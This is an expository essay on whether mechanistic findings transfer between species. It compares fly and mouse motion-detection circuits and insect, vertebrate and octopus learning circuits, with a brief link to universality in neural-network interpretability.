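# Carrying mechanistic findings from one brain to another, and what this suggests for neural networks

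## What it means for a finding to hold in another brain

Neuroscientists usually learn how part of the nervous system works in one species, such as a fruit fly, a mouse or a sea slug, and then ask whether the same account is true of another. The second species is often humans, whose brains researchers are not allowed to take apart or silence cell by cell. A finding transfers if it is true of the second species at a stated level of description, which can be as coarse as the task the brain performs or as fine as the molecules in its cells. The claim must state the level because two brains can perform the same task with hardly any wiring in common.

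A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals, mostly as brief pulses called spikes. It passes them on at junctions called synapses, where an arriving spike usually releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, that makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Many synapses strengthen or weaken with use, and most theories of learning build on this. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together do an identifiable job. A connectome is a map of the synaptic connections in a piece of nervous tissue or a whole nervous system. These terms do not fit every animal. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, comb jellies have a nerve net that is one continuous mesh without separate neurons or synapses, and they probably evolved it independently of other animals.

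A mechanism is the set of parts and causal relations that produces an effect. Knowing the mechanism makes it possible to predict what an intervention would do, for example that silencing a particular cell would stop the animal from turning, or that strengthening a particular synapse would make it turn sooner. A recording that only shows a cell firing whenever the animal turns does not support such predictions, because the cell might not help cause the turn.

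### Levels of description

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Comparisons between brains often need a finer division of the physical parts, which gives five levels: task, algorithm, circuit, cell type and molecule.

Two invented animals, a snail and a beetle, share the task of ignoring a single tap on the ground and fleeing at the third. They also share an algorithm. Each tap adds to a running total in proportion to its force, with an ordinary tap counting as 1, and the animal flees when the total reaches 3. But their circuits differ. In the snail, one large neuron holds the total as a voltage that steps up with every tap and triggers a spike at the threshold. In the beetle, forty small neurons that excite one another in a loop hold the total as their joint activity, which climbs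 until it drives the leg muscles.

A researcher who had studied only the snail could correctly predict that a tap of double force followed by an ordinary one will make the beetle run, since 2 + 1 = 3. The same researcher would be wrong to predict that killing one cell abolishes the beetle's response. An invented crab has three switches in a row, and each tap, hard or soft, trips the next one. The crab also flees at the third ordinary tap, so an observer who never varied the force would think all three animals worked the same way. After a double-force tap and an ordinary one, however, the crab stays put, because only two of its switches have tripped.

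Two brains can also match at a lower level without matching at a higher one. A snail, a beetle and a crab might all have inherited the same neurotransmitter yet have nothing in common in their wiring. Real cases also match at some levels and not others. Laurent (2016), in *Connectomics*, describes a learning rule in locusts by which a synapse changes strength according to the order and interval of spikes in the two cells it joins. The rule closely resembles one that physiologists had already found in vertebrates. The vertebrate synapses use glutamate, whereas the locust synapses may use acetylcholine, though Laurent calls this frustratingly unclear. Someone designing a drug needs to know which transmitter the synapses use, but for a theory of learning the transmitter may be an incidental result of ancestry.

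The main difficulty is choosing in advance the level at which to compare brains. Researchers could compare gene sequences, cell shapes, wiring diagrams, patterns of activity or the operations a circuit performs. Laurent points out that understanding any of these requires leaving out detail before anyone knows what can safely be left out.

### Homology, convergence and deep homology

Two brains can share a feature because both inherited it from a common ancestor, which is called homology, or because it arose independently in each lineage, which is called convergence. Which term applies depends on how the feature is described. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, because their common ancestor had forelimbs, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor could not fly.

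The camera eyes of octopuses and vertebrates are the textbook case of convergence, because their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye. The match is only partial, however, because their retinas are organized differently. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* explains that in octopuses and their relatives, light falls directly on the light-sensitive cells, which are all of one type. In vertebrates, light must first cross several layers of cells, and the retina contains other kinds of neuron that process the signal before it leaves the eye.

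Deep homology means that structures that may look very different share ancestral genetic programmes. Eyes are the standard example. If experimenters switch on the mouse version of the gene Pax6 in a fly's developing leg, an extra fly eye grows there. Proposed deep homologies between brains are more contentious. Barsotti, Correia and Cardona (2021), in *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, note that biologists have suggested deep homologies between distantly related groups based on gene expression, development and neural organisation. One such proposal, by Strausfeld and Hirth in 2013, links the central complex of insects and their relatives, a region for orientation and movement, with the basal ganglia of vertebrates.

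Homology gives a reason to expect shared parts, though each lineage has had time to alter them. Convergence is better evidence about algorithms. If two lineages with separate histories arrive at the same procedure, the problem probably favours it. Laurent values such cases for this reason but admits that clear ones are rare. The best example on Laurent's list concerns looming, the swelling of an object's image as it approaches. A visual neuron in the locust responds to looming by in effect multiplying signals, and neurons in the pigeon's thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, perform an equivalent operation. Their common ancestor was, as far as anyone knows, a sort of worm with neither a visual thalamus nor an insect's optic lobes. Deep homology complicates the inference. If both lineages built their circuits from the same inherited genes and cell types, that inheritance may have made a particular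 solution likely, and the agreement is weaker evidence than two wholly independent discoveries would be.

The time since two lineages split indicates how much they could have changed. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago according to *Development of subdomains in the medial pallium*, or about 310 million according to *Avian Cytogenomics*. For insects and mammals, the usual figure is about 550 million years, the middle of Laurent's range of 530 to 580 million. For octopuses and vertebrates, *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* gives over 500 million years, and Elagoz, Van Dijck and colleagues (2024) give about 580 million in *Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods*. The insect and octopus figures date the same event, the split between protostomes, which include insects and octopuses, and deuterostomes,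 which include vertebrates.

Its age is uncertain. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, combined genetic differences between living animals with dated fossils and placed it between about 574 and 553 million years ago. That estimate assumes that the main animal groups had not yet evolved when certain older fossil beds, which contain no recognisable animals, were formed. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, found a similar bed in Mongolia, also without animals, from a time when animals certainly existed. Using much older beds to set the maximum age, they date the origin of Bilateria, the slightly wider group of animals with a left and a right side, to around 667 to 705 million years ago. Guo, Roper-Smith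 and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran*, tested rival timescales, one of which dates the same group to only 545 million years ago. The dispute does not undermine the comparison of circuits, because on any of these dates flies and mice have been separated for some 200 million years longer than birds and mammals have, and probably more.

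### Why neuroscience concentrated on a few species

Early neuroscientists studied a wider range of animals than they do now. They worked out how the spike works in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, learned how synapses function from the sea slug *Aplysia*, and related wiring to behaviour in crayfish. According to The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective*, genetic tools that arrived in the early 2000s pushed the field towards mice, fruit flies and the worm *C. elegans*, because researchers could label, record from and manipulate chosen cells in those animals. Barsotti and colleagues add the zebrafish to these three.

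There is a good case for concentrating on a few species. Laboratories that work on the same species can share tools, databases and knowledge, and Barsotti and colleagues, who want more species studied, credit that sharing with advancing the field. Small animals that breed fast also suit the methods. Mapping every synapse in a brain requires long trials of sample preparation that use up many specimens, and when Barsotti and colleagues wrote, cost and imaging speed limited a practical sample to roughly a cubic millimetre. Finally, without detailed work on some animal, researchers would have no mechanism to test in the next one.

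Researchers who study only one species can mistake its peculiarities for general principles. The Transmitter gives the example of Gr28b.d, a receptor in fruit flies. When researchers studied it only in *Drosophila melanogaster*, the neurons downstream of it seemed to have a single purpose, avoiding high temperatures. Comparison with other *Drosophila* species then showed that the circuit's structure and the range of temperatures it responds to vary with the climate each species prefers. Laurent gives an example from the visual cortex of cats and macaques, where neighbouring neurons prefer edges of similar tilt, so that the preferences form an orderly map across the surface. The variety of visual cortex among mammals suggests that such a map is not a general rule, though early experimenters could easily have thought it was required for seeing edges.

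Laurent also borrows an argument from the physicist Yakov Frenkel that it is unwise to rely on one model, because a good model keeps only the essential features of a phenomenon, and no one can tell which those are until they understand it. *The power of diversity in neuroscience research models* (2026), an editorial in the *European Journal of Neuroscience*, adds that choosing the species to fit the question can make animal use more responsible and avoid needless duplication.

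Studying more species requires more permits and expertise, as well as new housing and protocols, and The Transmitter acknowledges that nobody knows how many species, or which ones, would be enough to establish a general feature. The number of species alone is a poor guide, because ten rodents that share a feature may all have inherited it from one ancestor. They are therefore weaker evidence for a claim about brains in general than a rodent, a fly and an octopus that share it. Close relatives are better for finding what changed in a circuit when a behaviour changed, because they differ less in other ways. Jourjine and Hoekstra (2021), in *Expanding evolutionary neuroscience*, propose developing "model clades", groups of related species, alongside single model species. Comparing species within a clade helps researchers find what changed, but it cannot show that a mechanism is general.

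### The extrapolator's circle

The choice of species raises a problem that more data on the model animal cannot solve. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, distinguish two uses of an animal. It can suggest a hypothesis about people, which requires only a loose resemblance. If it instead stands in for people in testing the hypothesis, there must be no difference between animal and human that would alter the result.

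Similar function is not enough to show that a finding about mechanism holds in another brain, because two systems can do the same thing in different ways. Clocks keep time by many different mechanisms. Birds drive air one way through their lungs with a set of air sacs, mammals draw it in and out with a diaphragm, and both fill the blood with oxygen. LaFollette and Shanks also cite the disposal of phenol, a poison that the body makes soluble by attaching either sulphate or glucuronic acid to it. Humans process 80% of it with sulphate and 12% with glucuronic acid, rats process 45% and 40%, and pigs rely almost wholly on glucuronic acid. Knowing that all three species can get rid of phenol is therefore no help to anyone who needs to know how they do it.

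Kinship is also an imperfect guide. Tests of whether chemicals cause cancer gave the same result in rats and mice for only 70% of the chemicals tested in both. LaFollette and Shanks add the example of phenol, which humans process more as rats do than as pigs do. They considered pigs the closer relatives of humans, but geneticists have since found that rodents are closer, so the example now favours kinship, though the argument does not depend on it.

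To trust an animal as a stand-in for humans, a researcher needs reason to think that the mechanism is the same in both. Getting that reason takes detailed knowledge of the human mechanism, and a researcher who has that knowledge already knows most of what they hoped to learn from the animal. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

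One response is to treat every animal result as a hypothesis and test it in people. That is sound when such a test is possible, but animal models exist largely because it often is not. Another response is to assume that results carry over unless there is evidence against it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this rule oddly lets researchers extrapolate more freely the less they know about the two species, because they know of fewer differences.

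Steel's own reply is comparative process tracing, which does not require knowing the whole human mechanism. Researchers first trace the process stage by stage in the model animal. They then compare only those stages in the target where a difference is likely and would change the conclusion. Sometimes comparing one late stage makes it unnecessary to compare several earlier ones. If a process runs from A through B and C to D, and any important difference at B or C would show up at D, then researchers need to compare only D.

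Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce. It causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. People exposed to it have more cancer, though that correlation alone does not prove a cause. To decide which rodent was the better guide to humans, toxicologists compared how the three species metabolize the poison, because metabolism often determines whether a chemical causes cancer. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison extremely well, while rats and humans did not. Later in the process, the poison bound to DNA in rat liver, and a characteristic mutation appeared in living rats and in cultured cells, including human cells. Toxicologists could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide without giving aflatoxin to people. Trott notes that some of the measurements compared human cells in a dish with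 cells in living rats, so the setting may account for some of the difference between species.

Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, sets out the theorem behind such a comparison. Suppose that a factor raises the chance of an effect in rats, and that the routes from the factor to the effect do not work in opposite directions. Then the factor also raises the chance of the effect in humans if and only if at least some humans have the mechanism intact. The theorem gives the direction of the influence but not its size. Russo objects that it does not identify the human mechanism either, since several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of causes and effects. That may be tolerable for a toxicologist, but the objection is more serious for a neuroscientist, who often wants to transfer the mechanism itself.

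The method also needs a sound idea of where species tend to differ, which has to come from earlier comparisons. Toxicologists had decades of these, but the record for brains is patchier. The Transmitter describes an analysis of gene activity in the retinas of 17 species, which found that the mix of cell types varies increasingly along the path from the light-sensitive cells to the ganglion cells, which send the signal on to the brain. Most of the variation is in the proportions of cell types, with few types gained or lost. Someone carrying a finding about the retina from mice to another vertebrate therefore has reason to check the ganglion cells first. Without such a record, the choice of which stages to compare is a guess, and the reasoning is circular again.

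### The same question in artificial neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain the behaviour of artificial neural networks by their internal parts, face the same question. Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits, where a feature is a direction or unit in a network's activity that represents something identifiable, such as a curve in an image. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats each trained network as one combination of architecture (the network's design), starting parameters and training data, and asks what a circuit found in one network can show about the others. Two circuits might match in their function, their position in the network, the point in training when they form, their relations to other components, or their geometry,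 and a match on one of these does not guarantee a match on the rest. In a passage Trott quotes, Olah and colleagues write that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it on every new network if universality holds in its strongest form, but would have to pick a few important networks and study each from scratch if it is mostly false.

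## Motion detection in flies and mammals, compared by wiring

Neuroscientists have traced, almost cell by cell, the circuits in the fruit fly's brain and the mouse's retina that detect visual motion. They can therefore compare the two circuits at every level, from the algorithm down to individual synapses.

### Why direction takes two sensors

A photoreceptor turns light into an electrical signal and measures the brightness of one point in the scene. When a bright edge crosses that point, the brightness rises in the same way whether the edge came from the left or the right, and switching on a lamp would also raise it. To signal direction, a circuit must combine signals from at least two points in a way that depends on which one changed first.

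The combination must also be nonlinear, meaning that the effect of two inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Chen, Gish and colleagues explain in *Direct comparison reveals algorithmic similarities in fly and mouse visual motion detection* (2023) that a cell that only added up its weighted inputs would have the same average output for both directions of motion.

Mauss, Vlasits and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Circuits for Direction Selectivity*, describe two simple models that meet these requirements. Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt published one of them in 1956 to explain how a weevil perceives motion. Their correlator delays the signal from one point, multiplies it by the signal from a neighbouring point, and subtracts the result of the mirror-image operation. If A(t) and B(t) are the signals from a left and a right point at time t, and τ is the delay,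 the output is

R(t) = A(t − τ) × B(t) − A(t) × B(t − τ)

Suppose the points are 5 degrees apart in the visual field and the delay is 50 milliseconds. A spot moving right at 100 degrees per second reaches A first and B 50 milliseconds later, just as the delayed signal from A arrives. If each signal is a pulse of size 1, the first product is 1. The second product is 0, because the delayed signal from B arrives long after the spot has left A. The output is +1, or −1 for a spot moving left at the same speed. A flash that lights both points at once makes the two products equal, so they cancel.

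The preferred speed is the spacing divided by the delay, 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 degrees per second. At half that speed, the delayed signal from A ends before the spot reaches B. Real neurons spread each signal out in time, so their response declines gradually as the speed moves away from the preferred speed.

For a repeating pattern of stripes, the correlator's preferred speed depends on the width of the stripes. If brightness varies across the stripes as a sine wave, the correlator's average output is proportional to sin(2πfτ) × sin(2πd/λ), where τ is the delay, d is the spacing of the inputs, λ is the width of one light-dark cycle, and f is the number of cycles that pass each second (the speed divided by λ). With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the output peaks at 5 cycles per second, so the best speed is 100 degrees per second for cycles 20 degrees wide and 200 degrees per second for cycles 40 degrees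 wide.

Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different detector in 1965, based on recordings from the rabbit's retina. It suppresses the response to motion in the wrong direction. Suppose A excites a cell and B inhibits it after the same 50-millisecond delay. A spot moving left reaches B first, so B's inhibition arrives together with A's excitation and the cell doesn't fire. A spot moving right reaches A first, so the cell fires before the inhibition arrives.

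A direction-selective neuron responds more to motion in its preferred direction than to motion in the opposite, or null, direction. Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017) note in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* that the Hassenstein-Reichardt correlator delays the input that preferred motion reaches first, whereas the Barlow-Levick detector delays the input that null motion reaches first. For decades, physiologists mostly used the correlator to explain motion detection in flies and the Barlow-Levick detector to explain it in mammals.

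### The circuit in the fly

A fruit fly's eye has about 750 lenses and resolves about 4.6 degrees, close to the spacing in the example. Each lens has a matching column of neurons in the brain, so neighbouring columns respond to neighbouring points in the scene. The signal splits one synapse beyond the photoreceptors. L1 cells feed an ON pathway, which responds to brightening, and L2 cells feed an OFF pathway, which responds to darkening.

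The first direction-selective cells are T4 in the ON pathway and T5 in the OFF pathway. A T4 cell's dendrites, the branches that collect its inputs, spread over about seven columns. The input cells that physiologists have recorded respond to light regardless of its direction of motion, so T4 and T5 must compute direction in their own dendrites.

T4 and T5 each come in four subtypes, which prefer forward, backward, upward and downward motion. The subtypes send their outputs to four separate layers of a region called the lobula plate, where large tangential cells add up signals from a wide part of the visual field. Mauss and colleagues report that silencing T4 and T5 abolished all motion responses in the tangential cells, and that every behavioural response to visual motion tested by 2017 depended on T4 and T5.

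The subtraction in the correlator's formula also has a counterpart in the lobula plate. Adjacent layers carry signals for opposite directions of motion, and inhibitory cells called LPi connect them, so motion in the null direction reduces a tangential cell's activity. When experimenters silenced the LPi cells, tangential cells no longer distinguished a scene moving in one direction from patterns with opposite motions, such as the expanding scene a fly sees when it moves forward.

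### The circuit in the mammalian retina

Mammals begin to compute direction inside the eye. Photoreceptors pass their signals to bipolar cells, which also come in ON and OFF kinds. Bipolar cells excite direction-selective ganglion cells, which are the retina's output cells. They also excite starburst amacrine cells, whose branches radiate in all directions from the cell body. A starburst cell has no separate output fibre, and its branches both receive signals and release transmitter.

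In 2002 Thomas Euler and colleagues found that the outer part of each starburst cell branch responds more to motion away from the cell body than to motion towards it. Each branch therefore has its own preferred direction. In 2011 Kevin Briggman and colleagues combined activity recordings with electron microscopy to find out which branches contact which ganglion cells. A ganglion cell that prefers leftward motion, for example, receives inhibition mainly from branches that point right. Rightward motion runs outward along those branches, so they release the inhibitory transmitter GABA and keep the ganglion cell quiet. They release much less GABA when motion runs leftward, towards the cell body, and the bipolar cells can then excite the ganglion cell. Researchers needed both results to explain the ganglion cell's preference, because the wiring alone does not show how a starburst branch responds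 to motion.

The branch's direction selectivity comes partly from its shape. In mice, the excitatory inputs lie nearer the cell body, and the branch releases transmitter near its tip. Signals take time to spread along the thin branch. Outward motion activates the inputs in the order the signal passes them, so their effects add up at the tip, much as in a correlator. Inhibition between neighbouring starburst cells may sharpen this selectivity, though researchers disagree about how much it contributes. In one experiment, mouse starburst cells remained strongly direction-selective after researchers genetically blocked their release of GABA.

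Rabbits also have starburst cells, but the wiring differs from that in mice. Excitatory inputs cover the whole length of each branch, and inhibitory inputs extend further out than they do in mice. In computer simulations, both arrangements produced direction selectivity, and each may suit the speeds at which images move across an eye of that size. A detailed account of the starburst cell in mice therefore does not fully apply even to another mammal.

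### Borst and Helmstaedter's comparison

Borst and Helmstaedter (2015), in *Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision*, drew three parallels between the circuits. Both flies and mammals process motion in separate ON and OFF pathways. Within each pathway, motion detection involves correlating signals with different time courses. The pathways then converge at the next synapse, producing four groups of cells that respond to both ON and OFF edges, with each group preferring a different cardinal direction.

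It is well established that both animals have separate ON and OFF pathways. It is less certain that the motion-detecting cells in both receive input from fast and slow cell types. In the fly, some of the cell types that feed T4 and T5 respond quickly and others slowly. Two reconstructions of the mouse retina, in 2014 and 2016, suggested a similar arrangement, with different types of bipolar cell contacting the inner and outer parts of a starburst branch. Mauss and colleagues, including Borst, later judged this less likely because another reconstruction had cast doubt on the neat division between bipolar cell types, and two sets of recordings had found no difference in the timing of their effects. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe slower inputs near the cell body and faster ones near the tip. Both animals certainly compare signals that arrive with different delays, but the delays may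 not have the same source.

Later work also qualified the four-direction match between flies and mice. Henning, Ramos-Traslosheros and colleagues (2022), in *Populations of local direction–selective cells encode global motion patterns generated by self-motion*, recorded from T4 and T5 cells at different positions in the visual field. Together, the cells encode six patterns of optic flow, the motion that an animal's own movement produces across its eyes, whereas the mouse retina encodes four. The difference fits the greater freedom of movement in flight.

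Zhao, Gruntman and colleagues (2025), in *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision*, worked out why the preferred directions vary. They recorded from H2, a tangential cell that collects signals from the T4 and T5 cells for back-to-front motion. Its preferred direction was horizontal near the middle of the eye but tilted downward towards the upper front. They then reconstructed 290 T4 cells from two of the four subtypes and found that the dendrites align with the local grid of columns in nearly the same way across the eye. The lenses do not sample the scene evenly, so the same alignment corresponds to different directions in different parts of the eye. The reconstructions gave no anatomical reason to divide the subtypes further. The fly has four kinds of T4 cell, but they prefer the four cardinal directions only near the centre of the eye.

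Borst and Helmstaedter also described differences between the two systems. According to the Max Planck Society's *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision*, the mouse combines ON and OFF signals early in its visual system. Its ganglion cells cover small areas, and the brain then combines their signals with other information. The fly's tangential cells cover large areas and already influence behaviour, for example by triggering a change of course through the wing muscles.

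The cells and transmitters also differ. The fly computes direction in whole neurons, each with one preferred direction, whereas a single starburst cell contains detectors for many directions. T4 and T5 excite their targets with acetylcholine. Starburst cells also release acetylcholine, but their GABA is the main signal that silences ganglion cells during null motion. Bipolar cells excite ganglion cells with glutamate, while the fly's LPi cells use glutamate to inhibit their targets.

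### Tests of the algorithm

Similar wiring does not guarantee similar responses, so Chen and colleagues showed mouse retinas stimuli closely matched to those used in earlier fly experiments. They measured calcium, which rises when a cell is active, in ON starburst cells and compared the results with recordings from fly T4 cells.

Maps of how the two cell types weighted light across space and time had a similarity of about 0.7 after adjustment for scale, where 1 would be identical. Both cell types' responses depended more on how many light-dark cycles passed per second than on speed, as the correlator predicts for stripes. In flickering noise, both reversed their preferred direction if the contrast flipped as the pattern moved, so that a light patch became dark at its next position. The correlator predicts this reversal too, because multiplying a positive signal by a negative one gives a negative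 product.

More surprisingly, both cell types responded less when the experimenters added a pattern moving in the null direction to one moving in the preferred direction, even though the combined pattern had twice the contrast. This rules out, for both the fly cell and the mouse cell, a common type of model in which a cell sums its inputs linearly and then amplifies large totals more than small ones.

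But the cells behaved differently in some tests. Chen and colleagues measured selectivity as the difference between the preferred and null responses divided by their sum. This index reached only about 0.2 in starburst cells, which means the preferred response was about 1.5 times the null response. In T4 cells it was 0.8 or more for many stimuli, which means the preferred response was at least nine times the null response. These ratios are rough because the mouse and fly experiments used different calcium indicators. The cells also differed when two neighbouring places changed brightness one after the other, with one brightening and the other darkening. Starburst cells responded mainly to the individual changes, whereas the responses of T4 cells depended more on their order.

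A study of dragonflies and macaque monkeys provides a second test in different animals. Researchers have usually explained insect motion vision by multiplication, as in the correlator, and motion vision in mammalian cortex by comparing squared signals. The two methods are mathematically related, because subtracting the square of two signals' difference from the square of their sum gives a multiple of their product, (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab. Both also miss the same cues, because they compare only two points at a time.

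Some moving patterns have a consistent relation among three points but not between any two. For example, each pixel could be +1 (light) or −1 (dark), and each new pixel could equal the product of two neighbouring pixels a moment earlier. The new pixel matches each neighbour only half the time, so the output of a detector that compares pairs averages to zero, even though the three pixels follow a strict rule that has a direction. In *Neural computations combine low- and high-order motion cues similarly*, Nitzany, Menda and colleagues recorded from single neurons in dragonflies and macaques and ran model simulations. They found that neurons in both animals combine two-point cues with more complex ones in similar ways.

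They interpret the departures from perfect multiplication or squaring as part of a shared strategy for capturing several kinds of cue. Their simulations led them to reject the alternative that neurons in both animals simply multiply imperfectly. The study extends the match to other species and to features that neither classic model predicts. It compares responses, not connections, so it is evidence about the algorithm but does not establish that dragonflies and monkeys share a circuit.

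### What the fly's wiring diagram left open

Early results gave fly researchers good reason to hope that a wiring diagram would explain how T4 works. A 2013 reconstruction found that two cell types, Mi1 and Tm3, provided more than 80% of T4's identified inputs, though half of all its inputs remained unidentified. The Mi1 and Tm3 synapses lay slightly apart, so the two types looked like the two arms of a motion detector. In recordings the next year, Mi1 responded at 71 milliseconds and Tm3 at 53, which seemed to confirm the idea.

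The proposal soon faced several objections. The offset between the synapses corresponded to only 1 degree of the visual field, far less than the eye resolves. In simulations, such small differences in space and time gave weak direction selectivity. Later recordings with a faster method found no difference in timing. Both cell types also appeared to be excitatory, but the Barlow-Levick detector they seemed to form requires inhibition. Silencing Tm3 left responses to slowly moving bright edges intact.

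In 2016 Juergen Haag and colleagues tested T4 by projecting light through a telescope onto single columns of the fly's eye. Lighting two columns in the preferred order produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to each alone, while lighting them in the null order produced a smaller response than lighting one column alone. T4 therefore combines the amplification of the Hassenstein-Reichardt correlator with the suppression of the Barlow-Levick detector, and simulations reproduced its sharp selectivity only when they included both. *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection* (Takemura, Nern and colleagues, 2017) described more complex inputs to T4 than either model requires, with excitatory and inhibitory synapses on different parts of the dendrite.

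Whether both pathways amplify responses to preferred motion remained disputed. *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* reports that recordings from T5 showed suppression of responses to null motion but no amplification of responses to preferred motion. For T4, Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, traced the amplification to excitation that arrives just as another input stops inhibiting the cell. Inhibition can open channels that let current leak away, which in effect divides the excitation, so removing the inhibition multiplies the response.

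In a simplified calculation, the voltage is E ÷ (1 + E + I), where E is excitation, I is inhibition and 1 is the ordinary leak. If E = 1 and I = 8, the voltage is 0.1. If the inhibition is removed but there is no excitation (E = 0, I = 0), the voltage is 0. If excitation arrives and the inhibition is removed (E = 1, I = 0), the voltage is 0.5, five times the effect of excitation alone. This is the only sense in which the cell has to multiply.

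The pathway from the eye to T4 and T5 also includes feedback. Henning, Ketkar and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila*, studied C2 and C3, two cell types that send inhibition back to earlier stages. Blocking either type made T4 respond strongly to flashes of the whole scene, which normally barely affect it. Blocking C2 and C3 also reduced the direction selectivity of T4 and T5. Silencing C2 alone made Mi1's response larger and slower. Wiring diagrams already included C2 and C3, but researchers had to block them to establish that they matter for motion detection.

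A wiring diagram also leaves out how a circuit changes with use. In two studies of the mouse retina, experimenters altered the relative timing of excitation and inhibition, and ganglion cells then preferred what had been their null direction, with no sign that the connections had changed. Laboratories studying the same five-cell circuit in the fly reached conflicting conclusions for years. The Zuckerman Institute's *Solving a Mystery 60 Years Old* attributes much of the conflict to laboratories using different stimuli on cells that adapt to visual input.

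Wiring is still informative. *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses* (2025) combined the fly connectome with a model of how neurons respond and reproduced the known preferences of T4 and T5. The model also suggests that another cell type, LC6, may be direction-selective. T4 and T5 are an easier test than LC6 because physiologists had already established their preferences.

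### Inheritance, convergence or an abstract description

The Max Planck Society's account left open whether the common ancestor of flies and mice already had such a circuit or the two lineages evolved it separately. Chen and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that the ancestor's visual system had any of the similarities, and Mauss and colleagues describe the comparable mechanisms as convergent solutions. The circuits differ in their cells, their transmitters and probably the source of the delay, which supports convergence but cannot rule out deep homology.

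Some of the agreement, however, would be expected between any two animals, because every motion detector has to compare signals from two places at different times in a nonlinear way. The fact that flies and mice both correlate signals with different time courses is therefore weak evidence of a shared design. That description is broad enough to cover both the fly's T4 cell and the branch of a starburst cell.

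The separation of ON and OFF pathways is more informative, because a correlator could multiply positive and negative signals without separating them. *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation* argues from models that a motion circuit benefits from processing light and dark differently. If so, flies and mammals could each have gained from the separation, since both lineages had to judge motion in the same kind of environment. But separate ON and OFF signals have other uses in vision, so motion detection may rely on a division that evolved for another reason.

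## Learning circuits in octopuses, insects and mammals, compared by wiring

Neuroscientists used an analogy with insects and mammals to explain how octopuses learn long before they could trace single cells through the octopus brain. In 2023 a partial connectome let them check the analogy. The overall layout of the circuit matched, but most cells in its middle layer were wired in a way the explanation did not account for.

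### What an expansion network does

An expansion network is a circuit in which few inputs spread to many cells, which then converge on few outputs. Its advantage is that the middle cells can respond to combinations of inputs.

Suppose two fruits, each with its own odour, are good to eat, but a plant that gives off both odours is poisonous. An output neuron receives the two odour signals directly, multiplies each by a weight, and triggers feeding when the total reaches 1. Either odour alone must trigger feeding, so each weight must be at least 1. The total for the poisonous plant is then at least 2, and the animal eats it. Adding a middle cell that fires only when both odours are present solves the problem if the direct weights are 1 and the middle cell's synapse on the output neuron has a weight of −2. The total is then 1 for either fruit and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the plant.

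The middle cell must respond nonlinearly to its combined inputs. A cell that only passed on the sum of the two signals would not help, because the output neuron can already add them.

If only a few middle cells are active at a time, they also make overlapping patterns easier to tell apart. Suppose each odour activates 30% of a large set of inputs, and two odours share half of their active inputs. Each middle cell samples four inputs at random and fires only if all four are active. One odour then activates 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of the middle cells. Of those cells, only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, also respond to the other odour, compared with 50% of the active inputs, so learning about one odour hardly affects the response to the other.

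Very sparse activity requires many cells. An odour that activates about 16 of 2,000 middle cells would usually activate none if there were only 50. Such sparse activity also makes a familiar odour harder to recognise when it has changed slightly, because a 90% overlap between the two versions falls to 66%.

### The mushroom body and the cerebellum

Insects learn about odours with the mushroom body, a paired structure in the brain. In a fruit fly, about 50 channels, each carrying a different odour signal, supply about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell combines about six channels, so each channel reaches 2,000 × 6 ÷ 50 = 240 cells on average. The Kenyon cells converge on far fewer output neurons, and the fly learns when the synapses between Kenyon cells and output neurons change strength.

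The cerebellum, at the back of the vertebrate brain, adjusts movements with practice. Its main input axons, the mossy fibres, contact tiny granule cells, of which humans have about 50 billion. A granule cell has only about four short dendrites, each of which usually samples a different mossy fibre terminal. The granule cells contact Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. In the standard theory, learning changes the synapses between granule cells and Purkinje cells.

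In 2017 Ashok Litwin-Kumar, Larry Abbott and colleagues published a theory of why these cells have so few inputs. It concerns the dimension of the middle layer, which is roughly the number of independent ways its activity can vary. If M cells vary equally, and c is the average squared correlation between pairs of cells, the dimension is

D = M ÷ (1 + (M − 1)c)

If 2,000 cells vary independently, c is 0 and the dimension is 2,000. If c is 0.01, the dimension drops to about 95. The Simons Foundation's *When Less Is More* (2017) reports the theory's main result, that giving each cell a small number of random inputs is the most effective way to maximize dimension, which makes learning easier.

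Giving Kenyon cells more inputs allows more combinations but makes the cells more alike. With one input each, the cells could be of only 50 kinds. There are 1,225 possible pairs of channels and about 15.9 million possible sets of six, so 2,000 cells with six random inputs would almost all differ. Inputs beyond six add little variety and increase the overlap between cells. Two cells with six random inputs share 0.72 of an input on average, but two cells with 25 share 12.5, half of what each receives, and would often fire together.

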